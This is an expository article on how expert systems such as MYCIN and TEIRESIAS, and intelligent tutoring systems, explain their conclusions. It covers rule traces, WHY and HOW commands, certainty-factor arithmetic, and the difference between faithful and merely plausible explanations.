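# How expert systems and tutoring systems explain their conclusions, and whether the explanations are faithful

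## Expert systems, tutoring systems and what makes an explanation faithful

An expert system is a computer program that applies specialist knowledge to a problem, such as choosing an antibiotic, and recommends an answer. An intelligent tutoring system is a program that takes a student through exercises, checks the work and decides what help to give. Both kinds date back to the 1960s and were the first programs designed to give reasons for their conclusions. The best-known expert system is MYCIN, which physicians and computer scientists at Stanford University developed in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections. Lacave and Diez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, describe it as the first expert system with a real ability to explain, and add that most systems at the time of their review gave poorer explanations than MYCIN.

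In this field, an explanation is any account a system gives of what it concluded, asked or advised, and why. An explanation can be clear and convincing without describing how the program reached its answer.

### The parts of an expert system

In *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, MYCIN's builders divide an expert system into a knowledge base, which holds rules and facts, and an inference engine, or interpreter, which applies the rules to the facts. A rule has the form "if these conditions hold, then conclude this". Some facts are general (blood is normally sterile), some come from the user and concern the case at hand, and the program adds others as it draws conclusions. Because the rules are stored as data, separate from the interpreter, the program can look them up and print them as well as run them, and the earliest explanations depended on this.

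Three invented rules about a car that has broken down are enough to show the interpreter at work:

- Rule 1: if the engine is not getting fuel and the tank is not empty, then the fuel filter is clogged.
- Rule 2: if the engine spluttered before it stopped, then the engine is not getting fuel.
- Rule 3: if the fuel gauge reads above zero, then the tank is not empty.

Suppose the goal is to find out whether the filter is clogged. The interpreter looks for a rule that concludes this and finds Rule 1. Rule 1 has two conditions, and each becomes a new goal. For "the engine is not getting fuel" the interpreter finds Rule 2, whose condition is that the engine spluttered. No rule concludes anything about spluttering, so the program asks the driver, who answers yes, and Rule 2 applies. For the second condition, about the tank, the interpreter finds Rule 3, asks about the gauge, and gets a reading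 of half full. Both conditions of Rule 1 now hold, so the program concludes that the filter is clogged.

This procedure, called backward chaining, starts from a goal and works back through the rules to the data. MYCIN mostly worked this way. Forward chaining starts from known data and derives whatever follows from them. The logic is the same in both, but in backward chaining every question the program asks the user comes from a rule it is trying to apply, so "why do you ask?" always has an answer. The steps from data to answer are called the line of reasoning, and a program's record of those steps in a particular case is called a trace.

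Medical rules are seldom certain, so MYCIN's rules carried certainty factors, numbers from -1 to 1 for how strongly the evidence counts for or against a conclusion. One rule gives the bacterium *E. coli* a factor of 0.4 as a possible cause of bacterial meningitis in patients taking corticosteroids. Clancey reports in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that the numbers in MYCIN's causal rules generally mixed likelihood with a judgment of costs and benefits, including how important it was to consider a diagnosis when choosing treatment. Because certainty factors are not probabilities, a doctor who took 0.4 for a 40 percent chance would misread the rule, even if the program had printed it exactly.

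### The parts of a tutoring system

Like an expert system, a tutoring system needs knowledge of its subject. It also needs a running estimate of what the student knows, usually called the student model. *SocraticRepair* (2026) describes the traditional design as a combination of subject knowledge, a student model and a teaching strategy that selects the next action. Zerkouk, Mihoubi and Chikhaoui (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of AI-based Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, add the user interface as a fourth part.

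VanLehn's *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* describes what a tutoring system does as two loops. The outer loop uses the student model to pick a task, such as an algebra problem. The inner loop runs once for each step the student takes, and it can give a hint or feedback and update the student model. Tutors differ in when they give hints. Andes, a physics tutor, gives a hint only when the student clicks for one, while the Algebra Cognitive Tutor also gives one after two wrong steps in a row.

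Many tutors judge steps by model tracing, which matches each of a student's steps to rules for correct and mistaken steps. In VanLehn's algebra example, a student has to solve 2.3x = 42.45 to two decimal places. The answer is 18.4565..., which rounds to 18.46, but the student types 18.45. If the designers have included a buggy rule, a rule that reproduces a known student mistake (here, faulty rounding), the tutor can match the entry and suggest that the student may have rounded badly. Without that rule, it can only mark the step wrong and invite the student to look again.

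A tutor therefore has to explain both the subject, such as why 18.46 is the answer, and its own judgment about the student. The rounding message is such a judgment, a guess about what the student was thinking. If the student mistyped instead, the message still gives the tutor's real reason for its feedback but is wrong about the student.

Large language models are programs that generate text after training on very large amounts of it. *ITAS* (2026), which describes a tutoring system for graduate students of quantum information science, credits them with making tutors conversational in a way that rule-based tutors could not be. The system's developers first had one model handle planning, teaching, pacing and the use of software tools, but that prototype invented tools and skipped lesson steps. They then split the work between specialized components and kept each student's state as structured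 data, a design close to the older division into parts.

### Three questions inside one "why"

Suppose the driver asks the car program why it identified the filter as the problem. If the driver wants to know what the system did, the trace shows that the engine spluttered, the gauge read half full, and Rules 2, 3 and 1 led from those facts to the filter.

Or the driver may want to know why a step is reasonable. The answer is that a clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor, so the engine fails, but none of the three rules contains this. Southwick (1991) makes the same point with a similar car in *Explaining reasoning*. Such an answer is a justification, the part of an explanation that gives grounds for a rule or step rather than reporting that the program used it. The program works without the justification, which Swartout, in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*,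 compares to a cook baking a cake without knowing what the baking powder is for.

Swartout had seen users ask both questions. In the spring of 1979 he had medical students and fellows run a program that recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug, and ask questions aloud, which he answered himself. One user asked how the program calculated a target level of the drug, which the program's own explanation routines could have answered. Another asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose, and Swartout had to explain that the patient was due for surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis.

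Neither a trace nor a justification shows that the conclusion is right. Even if every rule is sensible and the program applies each one correctly, the gauge may be stuck at half, with the tank empty and the filter clean. Clancey, who had tried to turn MYCIN into a teaching program, came to separate "reasonable" from "right" more sharply over time. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that in the 1970s his group thought of a rule's explanation as objective documentation of why the rule is correct. By 1993 he regarded such explanations as design rationales that people compose after the fact. They help a later reader see why someone wrote the rule, but they do not prove that the rule is correct.

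In teaching, there may not even be a single right answer. VanLehn describes Sherlock, a tutor for repairing aircraft electronics. Instructors at two Air Force bases disagreed over it because they valued repair time and the cost of parts differently. Its designers therefore used the feedback to tell students that a given action saves time but costs more, and that some experts would do something else.

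A "why" question can mean any of these things, and others. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* recounts that when the MYCIN group reviewed their program's poor answers, they found simple questions that could mean four or five things, depending on what the user knew, what information about the patient was available, and what had come up earlier. MYCIN's "why" command answered only a question about what the system was doing. It first restated the user's question in its own terms because, according to Scott, Clancey and colleagues in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, any "why" can be read in several ways.

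### Faithful and plausible

*Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) describes a project of the mid-1990s that used patient data to predict which pneumonia patients were at high risk and should be in hospital, and which could go home with antibiotics. One of the methods learned a rule that patients with asthma are at lower risk. Asthmatics tended to seek care sooner, and doctors considered them to be in great danger and treated them aggressively, which brought their death rate down. The pattern in the data was therefore real, but the rule was dangerous as a guide to whom to send home.

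A program with this rule might rate an asthmatic patient as low risk, and a doctor might ask why. If it prints "because the patient has asthma, and asthma lowers the risk", the explanation is faithful to a wrong rule. If it prints "because patients with asthma get prompt and intensive treatment, and fewer of them die", the explanation is true but unfaithful, because the rule contains nothing about treatment. The faithful explanation would probably make the doctor object immediately, while the other would sound informed and hide the fault.

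An explanation is faithful if it accurately reports the knowledge and reasoning that produced the output. Older texts call this property fidelity. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, makes a similar distinction and adds utility, which measures whether an explanation helps someone reach a goal, such as a more accurate decision. The distinction between faithful and plausible is easy to overlook. Lacave and Diez define explaining as setting something out so that the receiver understands it, learns from it and finds that it meets expectations. A false account of a program's reasoning could leave a user feeling that it had done all of that.

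Faithfulness is also much easier to check in a rule-based program than in a language model. The program can keep a trace, and anyone can compare the explanation with it. Sun points out that a language model's decision process is not directly observable, so researchers have to test for faithfulness indirectly.

### What Moore and Paris required

Moore and Paris (1991) gave the classic statement of the requirement in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*. They were building an explanation component for the Explainable Expert Systems framework, a toolkit for constructing expert systems. Their first requirement was fidelity: to earn trust, an explanation must accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning. They concluded that the program must compose its explanations from the same knowledge it uses to solve problems. They therefore rejected templates and canned text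 (text that a person writes in advance and the program displays unchanged), because systems change. In Swartout's digitalis program, for example, a serum calcium level above 10 led to a lower dose. If a programmer raised that threshold to 11 but forgot to update a canned sentence about it, the explanation would still give 10.

The ban on templates seems stricter than the argument for it justifies. MYCIN used templates to translate its rules into English, but Scott and colleagues describe these templates as belonging to the 60 or so basic functions of the rule language, so a new rule built from those functions needed no new text. Explanations drift from the program when someone writes a sentence for a whole step and the step later changes.

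Moore and Paris had eight further requirements:

| Requirement | What it asks of the explanation facility |
|---|---|
| Knowledge from multiple sources | Access to definitions, facts, problem-solving knowledge and a history of the run |
| Naturalness | Coherent text that follows human patterns of discourse, across a whole dialogue as well as within one answer |
| Responsiveness | Answers to follow-up questions, and an alternative when an explanation does not satisfy |
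| Flexibility | Several strategies for answering the same question |
| Sensitivity | Attention to the user's knowledge and goals, the problem situation and the earlier dialogue |
| Extensibility | Room for new types of question and new strategies |
| Portability | Strategies that work in any subject, to which builders can add their own |
| Adaptive capabilities | Automatic changes to strategies in the light of experience with users |

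Some of these support fidelity. Without a history of the run, a program could draw a true statement from its knowledge base but have no way to determine whether it had used that knowledge in the case. Others can reduce fidelity. Naturalness and sensitivity both require leaving things out, because users don't want to hear every step or what they already know, and each omission might remove something that mattered. A facility that adapted its strategies to users' reactions could also drift toward plausible explanations, because those are what satisfy users.

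The pull toward selective explanation is strongest when the program is meant to persuade. Moore and Paris show their system advising a programmer to replace one Lisp command with another. It plans the text to get the user to adopt the change. The knowledge base holds many differences between the two commands, and the explanation presents the one that bears on making the code easier to maintain, a goal the user shares. Everything the system prints is true and comes from its own knowledge. Using that knowledge protects against made-up statements, but a planner designed to persuade can still leave out facts that count against its recommendation.

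### Three ways of failing

An explanation can leave out a step that mattered. If the car program's explanation includes the spluttering but omits the gauge, the driver cannot see that the conclusion would no longer hold if the gauge were stuck. Many other steps can be left out without harm. Swartout's digitalis program included its own record-keeping in its explanations, such as adding a condition to a list of reasons, and he thought this was more likely to confuse a physician than to help. A fair test of whether a step matters is whether the answer could have been different without it.

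An explanation can also replace the real steps with others. The line of explanation, meaning the steps a system presents to the user, then differs from the line of reasoning. For example, the car program might support its answer with a low fuel-pressure reading that the driver entered but no rule used. The argument could be sound and still misreport how the program got its answer. Some researchers have done this on purpose with reconstructive explanation, in which a separate problem-solving process builds the explanation after the answer is known. Lacave and Diez note that arguments that played no part in the reasoning may be added to improve such an explanation.

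An explanation can also contain an invented reason. Suppose the car program says the filter is at fault because it is past its service date, when no rule mentions service dates and nobody has entered one. Unlike a replaced step, this reason has no basis in the knowledge base or the case. A program that only translates its own trace has little opportunity to invent reasons, but a language model that words the explanation freely has much more.

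### Why people wanted explanations

How much each of these failures matters depends on the explanation's purpose. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* lists five overlapping purposes: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion.

One of the original motives for displaying MYCIN's current rule was to help its builders find errors. Debugging requires faithful explanations, because an account of steps the program did not take leads the builder to the wrong rule. Faithfulness is also necessary for understanding, which the MYCIN group took to mean understanding the contents of the knowledge base and the line of reasoning.

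In education, the importance of faithfulness depends on what the student wants to know. A medical student needs a true account of the disease, and may learn more from a good textbook argument than from a faithful report of a program's shortcuts. From a faithful report of the asthma rule, the student would learn something false. Faithfulness does matter when the student wants to know why the tutor marked a step wrong or chose a particular exercise.

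An explanation can win acceptance or persuade without being faithful, and there were strong commercial and clinical reasons to pursue both goals. The MYCIN group surveyed 200 physicians and found that high-quality explanation was the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program. But the group did not think persuasion was enough. Physicians are morally and legally responsible for what they do with advice, so the group thought they had to understand the grounds for it well enough to accept that responsibility. Southwick turned this view into a standard, proposing to measure an explanation by whether the user can act on the conclusion or refute it. He warned that some explanations leave users happy with a conclusion but without the information they need to refute it.

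## Recording the reasoning and answering "why" and "how"

A user who wants to act on a conclusion, or refute it, first needs to see the steps behind it. MYCIN's builders discovered this through debugging. One of them, Edward Shortliffe, had added a command called RULE that printed the rule the program was currently trying, in the programming language LISP. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the group realised at its weekly meetings that the same display would help a physician if it were in English, so they wrote a translator. Randall Davis then replaced RULE with WHY, which follows the reasoning up towards the program's overall goal, and added HOW, which follows it down towards the data. Both commands belong to TEIRESIAS, the program Davis wrote to explain MYCIN's behaviour and help experts correct its rules.

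### Four design steps

In *Explanation* (1980), Davis assumes that a replay of what a program did can explain it, provided that the replay has the right level of detail. He illustrates this with a chess program. If it justifies a move by reporting that it picked the best choice, the player learns nothing about how it chose. If it lists the movements of data between the machine's registers, the game disappears from view. Davis arrived at the level for MYCIN, and at the rest of the design, in four steps:

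1. Choose the smallest unit of behaviour to explain. Davis chose the use of a single rule, so no explanation could go into finer detail than that.
2. Make the program log its behaviour at that level. Davis altered MYCIN's interpreter to record every attempt to use a rule.
3. Choose a framework in which a person can make sense of the log. MYCIN's backward chaining already produced a tree of goals and subgoals, and this served as the framework.
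4. Write a program that reads the log through the framework and answers questions about it.

Finding a framework is harder than keeping a log, and some programs may not have one. A diagnostic program that uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, could log every multiplication, but Davis doubted that a physician would recognise the log as reasoning at any level of detail. He concluded that builders had to plan for explanation from the start and could not add it to a finished system. Even MYCIN's framework did not cover everything, because much of the final choice of drugs ran as LISP code outside the rules, and TEIRESIAS could not explain it.

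Scott and colleagues call the log a history tree. Each node is a goal, with a note of how MYCIN pursued it (by asking the user or by trying rules), whether each rule succeeded, and if not, why not. Each subgoal sits one level below the goal whose rule called for it. Part of the tree for a consultation about a bacterium in a blood culture looks like this:

- Goal: the identity of the organism. MYCIN asked question 7, tried Rule 009, which failed, and tried Rule 003, which succeeded.
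  - Goal: its Gram stain, a dye test that divides bacteria into two large groups. MYCIN asked question 11.
  - Goal: its category. MYCIN tried Rule 037, which succeeded.
    - Goal: whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. MYCIN asked question 15.

### Turning a rule into English

Inside MYCIN, Rule 009 has this form:

```
PREMISE: ($AND (SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG)
               (SAME CNTXT MORPH COCCUS))
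ACTION:  (CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENTITY NEISSERIA TALLY 800)
```

CNTXT stands for the object under discussion, here an organism. The 800 is a certainty factor of 0.8, which the program stores as a whole number because whole-number arithmetic took less computation. Each function, such as SAME or CONCLUDE, has a phrase with blanks, which the translator fills with the English names of whatever the rule mentions. The result reads: if the Gram stain of the organism is negative and its morphology is coccus (spherical), then there is strongly suggestive evidence (.8) that its identity is Neisseria.

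CONCLUDE also has a template that labels its slots in order: object, parameter, value, tally, certainty factor. The template lets the explanation program search rules as well as print them. To find every rule that could identify an organism as Neisseria, the program takes the stored list of rules about identity and keeps those with NEISSERIA in the value slot.

The fixed phrases can still mislead. MYCIN words one of its conditions as "the category of the organism is not known with certainty". The condition holds only if some candidate category has a certainty factor of at least 0.2 and below 1. It therefore fails when there is no candidate category at all, although a physician would suppose that it holds. Davis had found that users often misunderstood such phrases, so when a user asks how MYCIN will establish the condition, TEIRESIAS prints the numerical limits at the end of the answer.

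### Climbing and descending the tree

In the consultation that Scott and colleagues reproduce, MYCIN asks in question 15 whether the patient's infection is hospital-acquired, and the physician types WHY. The program finds the current goal in the tree, looks one level up, and prints Rule 037, which connects the two goals. The display separates what MYCIN has established from what it still needs. It has established that the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*. The program also prints the rule's other conclusion, weak evidence (0.1) for *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

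Asking WHY again moves the explanation up another level. MYCIN is trying to determine the category because Rule 003 can use it to identify the organism. If the culture came from a sterile source, the rule finds members of the category whose response to oxygen matches the organism's, and concludes with a certainty factor of 0.9 that each match is the organism's identity.

HOW traces the reasoning in the opposite direction from WHY. Each line of the display is numbered, and the physician can ask how MYCIN established any of them. For the Gram stain, MYCIN answers "You said so" and gives the number of the question the physician answered. For the finding that the organism is facultative, it cites Rule 027 and the certainty that rule contributed.

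HOW also covers rules that MYCIN has not yet tried. In one of Davis's examples, the goal is to decide which organisms the treatment should cover, and the answer lists Rule 095 as in use, Rule 162 as having already contributed a conclusion, and Rule 115 as still to come. The log doesn't include future steps, so TEIRESIAS has to simulate what MYCIN's interpreter would do. It omits any rule that the patient's data already exclude, which keeps the answer short and helps the user avoid exploring rules that would fail.

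An answer about future reasoning is therefore a prediction made by separate code. Davis acknowledged that almost any change to the way MYCIN controlled its reasoning would require a matching change in TEIRESIAS. If a programmer forgot to make that change, every rule would still print correctly, but HOW would describe the old interpreter. Moore and Paris worried that canned text could stop matching the program, and the same problem applies to this code even though it contains hardly any text.

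### Why MYCIN did not reach a conclusion

Physicians also ask why MYCIN did not reach a particular conclusion. To explain why MYCIN ruled out streptococcus, the program collects every rule that could have concluded streptococcus, then searches the history tree for what stopped each one. In an example from Scott and colleagues, there is one such rule, Rule 033, which requires a spherical organism. MYCIN had already found that the organism was not spherical, so it never tried the rule. If the physician asks why the organism cannot be spherical, the answer is that the organism is definitely a rod, which excludes every other shape.

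A rule may also go unused because no goal required it or because it would have made the reasoning circular, as Rule 112 would have done in one consultation. To identify the organism, MYCIN looked for an earlier organism that might be the same one. This required knowing how the organism responded to oxygen, which in turn required knowing its category. Rule 112 could have supplied the category, but only from the organism's identity, which MYCIN was still trying to determine. MYCIN therefore skipped the rule, and it could print the full circle of reasoning on request.

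These answers can cover only rules that are in the knowledge base. If the rule that would have settled the matter is missing, the program lists the other rules that failed. Davis used this for debugging. He deleted a rule and ran a case in which MYCIN then proposed *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which the expert rejected. MYCIN had proposed it partly because the organism's category was unknown, so the expert asked how MYCIN had established that the category was unknown. The answer listed two rules that had failed. One applied only to infections caught in hospital, and the other required, among other things, meningitis in a very young infant. The expert saw from this that MYCIN should have been able to work out the category, and began entering a new rule.

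The log was complete, but only someone who knew what should be there could notice the gap. HOW lists failed rules only in debugging sessions like this one, because Davis thought they would not normally help other users. They might, however, help someone trying to refute a conclusion.

### The certainty arithmetic

Davis also prints the hospital-infection dialogue, but with different numbers. In his version, two rules concern whether the organism is facultative. Rule 027 gives 0.8 in favour, Rule 033 gives 0.2 against, and TEIRESIAS reports a cumulative certainty of 0.6.

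This follows MYCIN's original method. The program kept one running total of the evidence for a conclusion and another of the evidence against it, then subtracted the second from the first, so 0.8 for and 0.2 against gave 0.6. Each new piece of evidence raised its total by a fraction of the remaining distance to 1. Two factors X and Y in the same total combined to X + Y(1 − X), so 0.4 and 0.5 made 0.7.

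The subtraction had an unwelcome effect, which *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes. Eight or nine rules with factors between 0.4 and 0.8 could bring the evidence for a conclusion to about 0.999. One contrary rule at 0.8 would then cut the result to 0.199. Many of MYCIN's conditions treated anything up to 0.2 as unknown, so a single rule could cancel all the others. Bill van Melle therefore changed the formula for combining a positive with a negative factor, and from about 1977 the new version went into all systems built with EMYCIN, the general-purpose framework derived from MYCIN:

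CF = (X + Y) / (1 − min(|X|, |Y|))

With 0.999 and −0.8, this gives 0.199 / 0.2 = 0.995. With Davis's 0.8 and −0.2, it gives 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. The same two rules yield 0.6 in one version of the program and 0.75 in another, so a faithful explanation has to print the number that the running version computed.

Scott and colleagues' version of the dialogue has neither figure. In it, Rule 027 supplies both pieces of evidence, 0.8 that the organism is facultative and 0.2 that it is anaerobic, meaning it grows without oxygen. MYCIN keeps a separate certainty for each candidate value, so it subtracts nothing and facultative stays at 0.8. *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) already contained these figures, so they are not a later correction of Davis's.

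The transcripts are inconsistent in other ways too. Rule 033 concerns oxygen in Davis's version and streptococcus in Scott's. Within Davis's own chapter, Rule 050 identifies *Pseudomonas* in one example and the Enterobacteriaceae in another. In the published history tree, Rule 009 fails on its first condition, a negative Gram stain. But the organism in the accompanying dialogue is Gram-negative, so the rule should fail on shape instead. The transcripts are good evidence for the form of MYCIN's answers but poor evidence for what its rules contained at any one time.

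The choice between 0.6, 0.75 and 0.8 affects conclusions further up the tree, but WHY does not show how. A rule's certainty factor applies in full when all the rule's conditions are certain. Otherwise MYCIN multiplies it by the tally, the certainty of the weakest condition. Suppose the physician answers question 15 with a plain no and the organism's stain and shape are certain. The weakest condition of Rule 037 is then that the organism is facultative, and the rule contributes 0.48, 0.60 or 0.64 towards the Enterobacteriaceae, depending on which figure MYCIN holds for that condition. WHY displays 0.8 in all three cases. This is the correct strength of the rule, but a physician could easily mistake it for the strength of the evidence in this patient.

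Differences of this size seldom changed the treatment. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reports that in 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases after rounding every rule's factor to a coarser scale. When they rounded to multiples of 0.2, seven cases kept the same list of organisms and all ten kept the same therapy. When they allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1, nine cases had a different list, but seven still had the same therapy, probably because one drug can cover many organisms. An explanation that gives a factor to two decimal places therefore suggests more precision than the advice depended on.

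It is also unclear what a certainty factor measures. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) showed that the original definition of certainty factors was inconsistent with the functions MYCIN used to combine them. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe later recommended belief networks, a similar representation with a firm basis in probability theory.

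### How much to show

Asking WHY repeatedly shows the user one rule at a time, and some rules add little information. Under rule 140, for example, an organism that is Gram-positive and a rod is classed as a Gram-positive rod. Davis wanted TEIRESIAS to skip such steps, so he needed to measure how informative each one was. He chose −(log CF), where CF is the rule's certainty factor. The measure is based on a rough analogy with information theory, in which an improbable message carries more information than an expected one. A rule with a certainty factor of 1.0 scores zero, and the score rises as the factor falls.

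His example is a question about whether a significant number of organisms grew in the culture. Three rules connect it to the choice of organisms to treat:

| Rule | What the rule connects | CF | −(log CF), natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 054 | Significant numbers of the organism → disease that needs treatment | 0.9 | 0.105 |
| 021 | Disease that needs treatment → the culture site is a focus of infection | 1.0 | 0 |
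| 095 | Focus of infection in the abdomen or pelvis → organisms the treatment should cover | 0.9 | 0.105 |

The scores add up to 0.21. TEIRESIAS scales the whole distance from the current question to the top of the tree to 10, so the base of the logarithm makes no difference. The three steps make up roughly two-fifths of that distance, so if the physician types WHY 4, TEIRESIAS combines them into one sentence, saying that MYCIN is asking about significant numbers to determine which organisms the treatment should cover. If that is too brief, the command EXPLAIN goes through the same reasoning in full, and EXPLAIN 2 goes through it in steps about half as large.

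Davis claimed little for the formula, which he saw mainly as a way to adjust the level of detail. It does not account for what the user knows, and since certainty factors are not probabilities, he saw no formal reason for their logarithms to mean anything.

The weak point is assigning zero to every rule with a certainty factor of 1.0. This is right for Rule 140, whose conclusion only restates its conditions, so an explanation that keeps the conditions can drop the conclusion without loss. Rule 021 also has a factor of 1.0, but it isn't a definition. It applies only if the specimen is less than seven days old. With an older specimen the rule would fail and this line of reasoning would break, yet the folded answer omits the time limit. Rule 162 is a more serious case. It concludes with certainty that treatment should cover *Bacteroides*, a group of bacteria, if the organism is in the blood,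 it entered through the gut, and the patient is a compromised host (someone with weakened defences). MYCIN asks the physician to judge whether the patient is a compromised host. Treating Rule 162 as empty and folding it away would hide that part of the prescription rested on this judgment.

In rules like these, 1.0 can mean "always do this" as well as "true by definition". Lower factors are ambiguous too, because they also mix likelihood with the harm a mistake could do. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the rule about burned patients gives *Pseudomonas* extra weight because the infection is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. The formula also ranks the weakest evidence as the most informative, giving a factor of 0.2 about fifteen times the score of a factor of 0.9. It gives no score to negative factors, which a few of MYCIN's rules have.

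Folding also hides the certainty factors. The factors of the three rules behind WHY 4 multiply to 0.81, but the sentence TEIRESIAS prints contains no number.

Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, report that people seldom used WHY with a number, because they had to choose the level of detail themselves. Their experimental program chooses the level from ratings. Its builders rate each concept's complexity and importance when they enter it, and users rate their own expertise from 1 to 10. The program mentions concepts whose complexity lies between the user's expertise and a ceiling two points higher, and each request for more detail raises the ceiling by two points. It always includes the two ends of the chain and any concept whose importance exceeds the user's expertise by two points or more.

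Their example explains how an overactive parathyroid gland leads to kidney stones. At expertise 3, the complexity range runs from 3 to 5, and the only intermediate concept within it is high blood calcium (complexity 3). The program answers that the overactive gland causes high blood calcium, which causes the stones. If the user asks for more detail, it adds the breakdown of bone (complexity 6) and calcium in the urine (7). At expertise 6, high blood calcium falls below the complexity range, but the program still includes it because its importance is 8.

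Importance ratings fix one fault in Davis's measure, since a builder can mark a step as essential whatever its certainty factor. But the builders set the ratings in advance, based on how much a concept matters to understanding a disease in general. They cannot foresee that the conclusion about one patient will depend on the age of a specimen. The short answers also leave out the uncertainty in the causal chain, because the program prints "caused by" for every link. The links from bone breakdown to high blood calcium and from urinary calcium to stones have factors of 0.6 and 0.5, so the chain as a whole can be no stronger than 0.3.

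A safer method would check the conditions of each omitted rule and keep any that could have failed in this patient. The history tree contains most of the information needed for this check, but neither −(log CF) nor the complexity and importance ratings involve such a check.

### Accuracy before comprehensibility

Davis put accuracy first among his design criteria, then comprehensibility, then ease of use, power and speed, and he settled conflicts in that order. He admits he was tempted to "dress things up just a bit" and hide MYCIN's less impressive parts. The temptation came from wanting the explanations to be comprehensible, because some of MYCIN's decisions had computational reasons that are hard to put in lay terms. He resisted it because a debugging tool is useless if it makes the program look better than it is.

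The ranking had a drawback. MYCIN's first eight or nine questions come from a start-up routine that uses a few non-standard mechanisms. These questions look like all the others on the screen, so a user who types WHY in response to one may uncover some baffling operations. Davis left the operations visible. He writes that each had a good reason, but that explaining it to a non-programmer would take a long discussion.

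He wrote special answers for questions and conclusions that the goal tree could not account for. One deals with conclusions that MYCIN draws silently. For example, a user says that a culture came from blood, and a later rule refers to a normally sterile site. If the user asks how MYCIN established that the site was normally sterile, answering only "You said so" would be false, because the user said only "blood". TEIRESIAS therefore also lists the sites that count as sterile, including blood, so that the user can see the missing step.

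Another special answer is harder to defend. MYCIN asks for certain standard facts about every culture as soon as the culture comes up, because clinicians are used to presenting cases that way. No rule prompts these questions, so there is no rule for WHY to display. When a user asks why MYCIN wants to know the site of a culture, TEIRESIAS replies that the site is one of two standard attributes of a culture and may be useful later, being "very important" for identifying an organism and "significant" for deciding whether an organism is a contaminant. TEIRESIAS chooses these words by counting the rules that use the site. Many use it to draw conclusions about identity, and fewer use it to draw conclusions about contamination.

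The opening of the reply is close to the real reason for the question, which is that the builders put the site on a standard list. The rest describes the knowledge base accurately, but the system did not use that information to produce the question. In defence of the reply, Davis argues that the builders chose standard facts because they were informative, so the number of times a fact is used suggests why they chose it.

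The rule count is only a rough guide to importance, though. MYCIN's rule format made experts split "if A or B or C, then D" into three rules, which triples the count without adding any medical knowledge. The count also gives a rule with a certainty factor of 0.1 the same weight as a rule with a factor of 1.0, and it includes rules that could never apply to the patient. A physician who reads "very important" will take it for a medical opinion, though no expert gave one. TEIRESIAS could have printed the number of rules instead, which would have been just as easy to compute, and let the physician decide how much weight to give it.

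## Finding what a rule trace leaves out

A medical student needs more from a program's explanation than a physician consulting it does, because the student will have to solve the next case without the program. Clancey encountered this need when he built GUIDON, which taught medical students by taking them through cases with MYCIN's rules. The MYCIN group had assumed that students could learn from rules that experts had written and MYCIN could print in English. Clancey expected only to reuse the existing explanation commands, and was surprised at how little they helped students. MYCIN recorded its own steps accurately but had no record of why the experts had built the rules as they did.

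### The steroids rule

Clancey's main example is Rule 543, which concerns meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain:

- If the infection is meningitis,
- and only circumstantial evidence is available,
- and the meningitis is bacterial,
- and the patient is receiving corticosteroids,
- then there is evidence for *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1).

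In one consultation, MYCIN asks whether the patient is a compromised host, and the user types WHY three times. The first answer is Rule 343, under which a patient who is not a compromised host is definitely not immunosuppressed. The second is Rule 395, under which a patient who is not immunosuppressed has definitely not received corticosteroids. The third is Rule 543. The user then answers no, and MYCIN concludes that the patient has not received corticosteroids, without asking about them.

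Every line of this trace matches what the program did, but a student could not learn from it why MYCIN asks such a broad question to find out about one drug. MYCIN does so because a single no can settle several narrower questions. Rules 343 and 395 exist to save questions, but MYCIN prints them in the same format as its medical findings and with the highest certainty, 1.0. If a physician says no without thinking of the patient's steroid tablets, MYCIN treats them as ruled out.

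The student also cannot find out why MYCIN establishes meningitis before determining whether it is bacterial, or why steroids are evidence for these three bacteria.

### Clauses that control the questions

MYCIN checks a rule's clauses in the order they are written, although in logic, conditions joined by "and" can stand in any order. Checking a clause can create a new goal with its own questions, so the order of the clauses determines the order of the investigation. Rule 543 begins with the same three clauses as Rule 535, which links alcoholism to meningitis. These clauses, which Clancey calls context clauses, state when the rule applies. They also make MYCIN determine the kind of infection before it considers particular organisms.

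The plan behind them is to work from the general to the specific. Clancey had to reconstruct it by drawing MYCIN's goals as a tree and listing the order in which the program settled them. Rule 092, at the top of the tree, has the form of a rule but works as a procedure. Its conditions are to gather information about cultures and current treatment, determine which organisms from the cultures need treating, and consider circumstantial evidence for others. Davis knew about the practice. A footnote in *Explanation* says that rule authors had ordered some clauses so that MYCIN would look into certain matters first, and that nothing in the system marked which rules they had adjusted.

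Other clauses prevent pointless questions. Rule 535 checks that the patient is over 17 before the program asks about alcoholism, because the rule's writers assumed that younger patients are not alcoholics. If the patient is 16, the trace correctly shows that the rule failed on age, but a student may conclude that age affects which bacteria alcoholics catch. The rule also fails for a 16-year-old who does drink heavily. Clancey suggests attaching a certainty factor to links like the one between age and alcoholism, since they are not true by definition.

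Some of these screening clauses are safe. One rule checks that a complete blood count is available before it uses the white cell count, which is part of it. But MYCIN's developers wrote screens inconsistently, some as clauses and others as separate rules, so nobody can pick them out by their form. One of the separate rules concludes that a patient with no history of surgery has not had heart surgery either.

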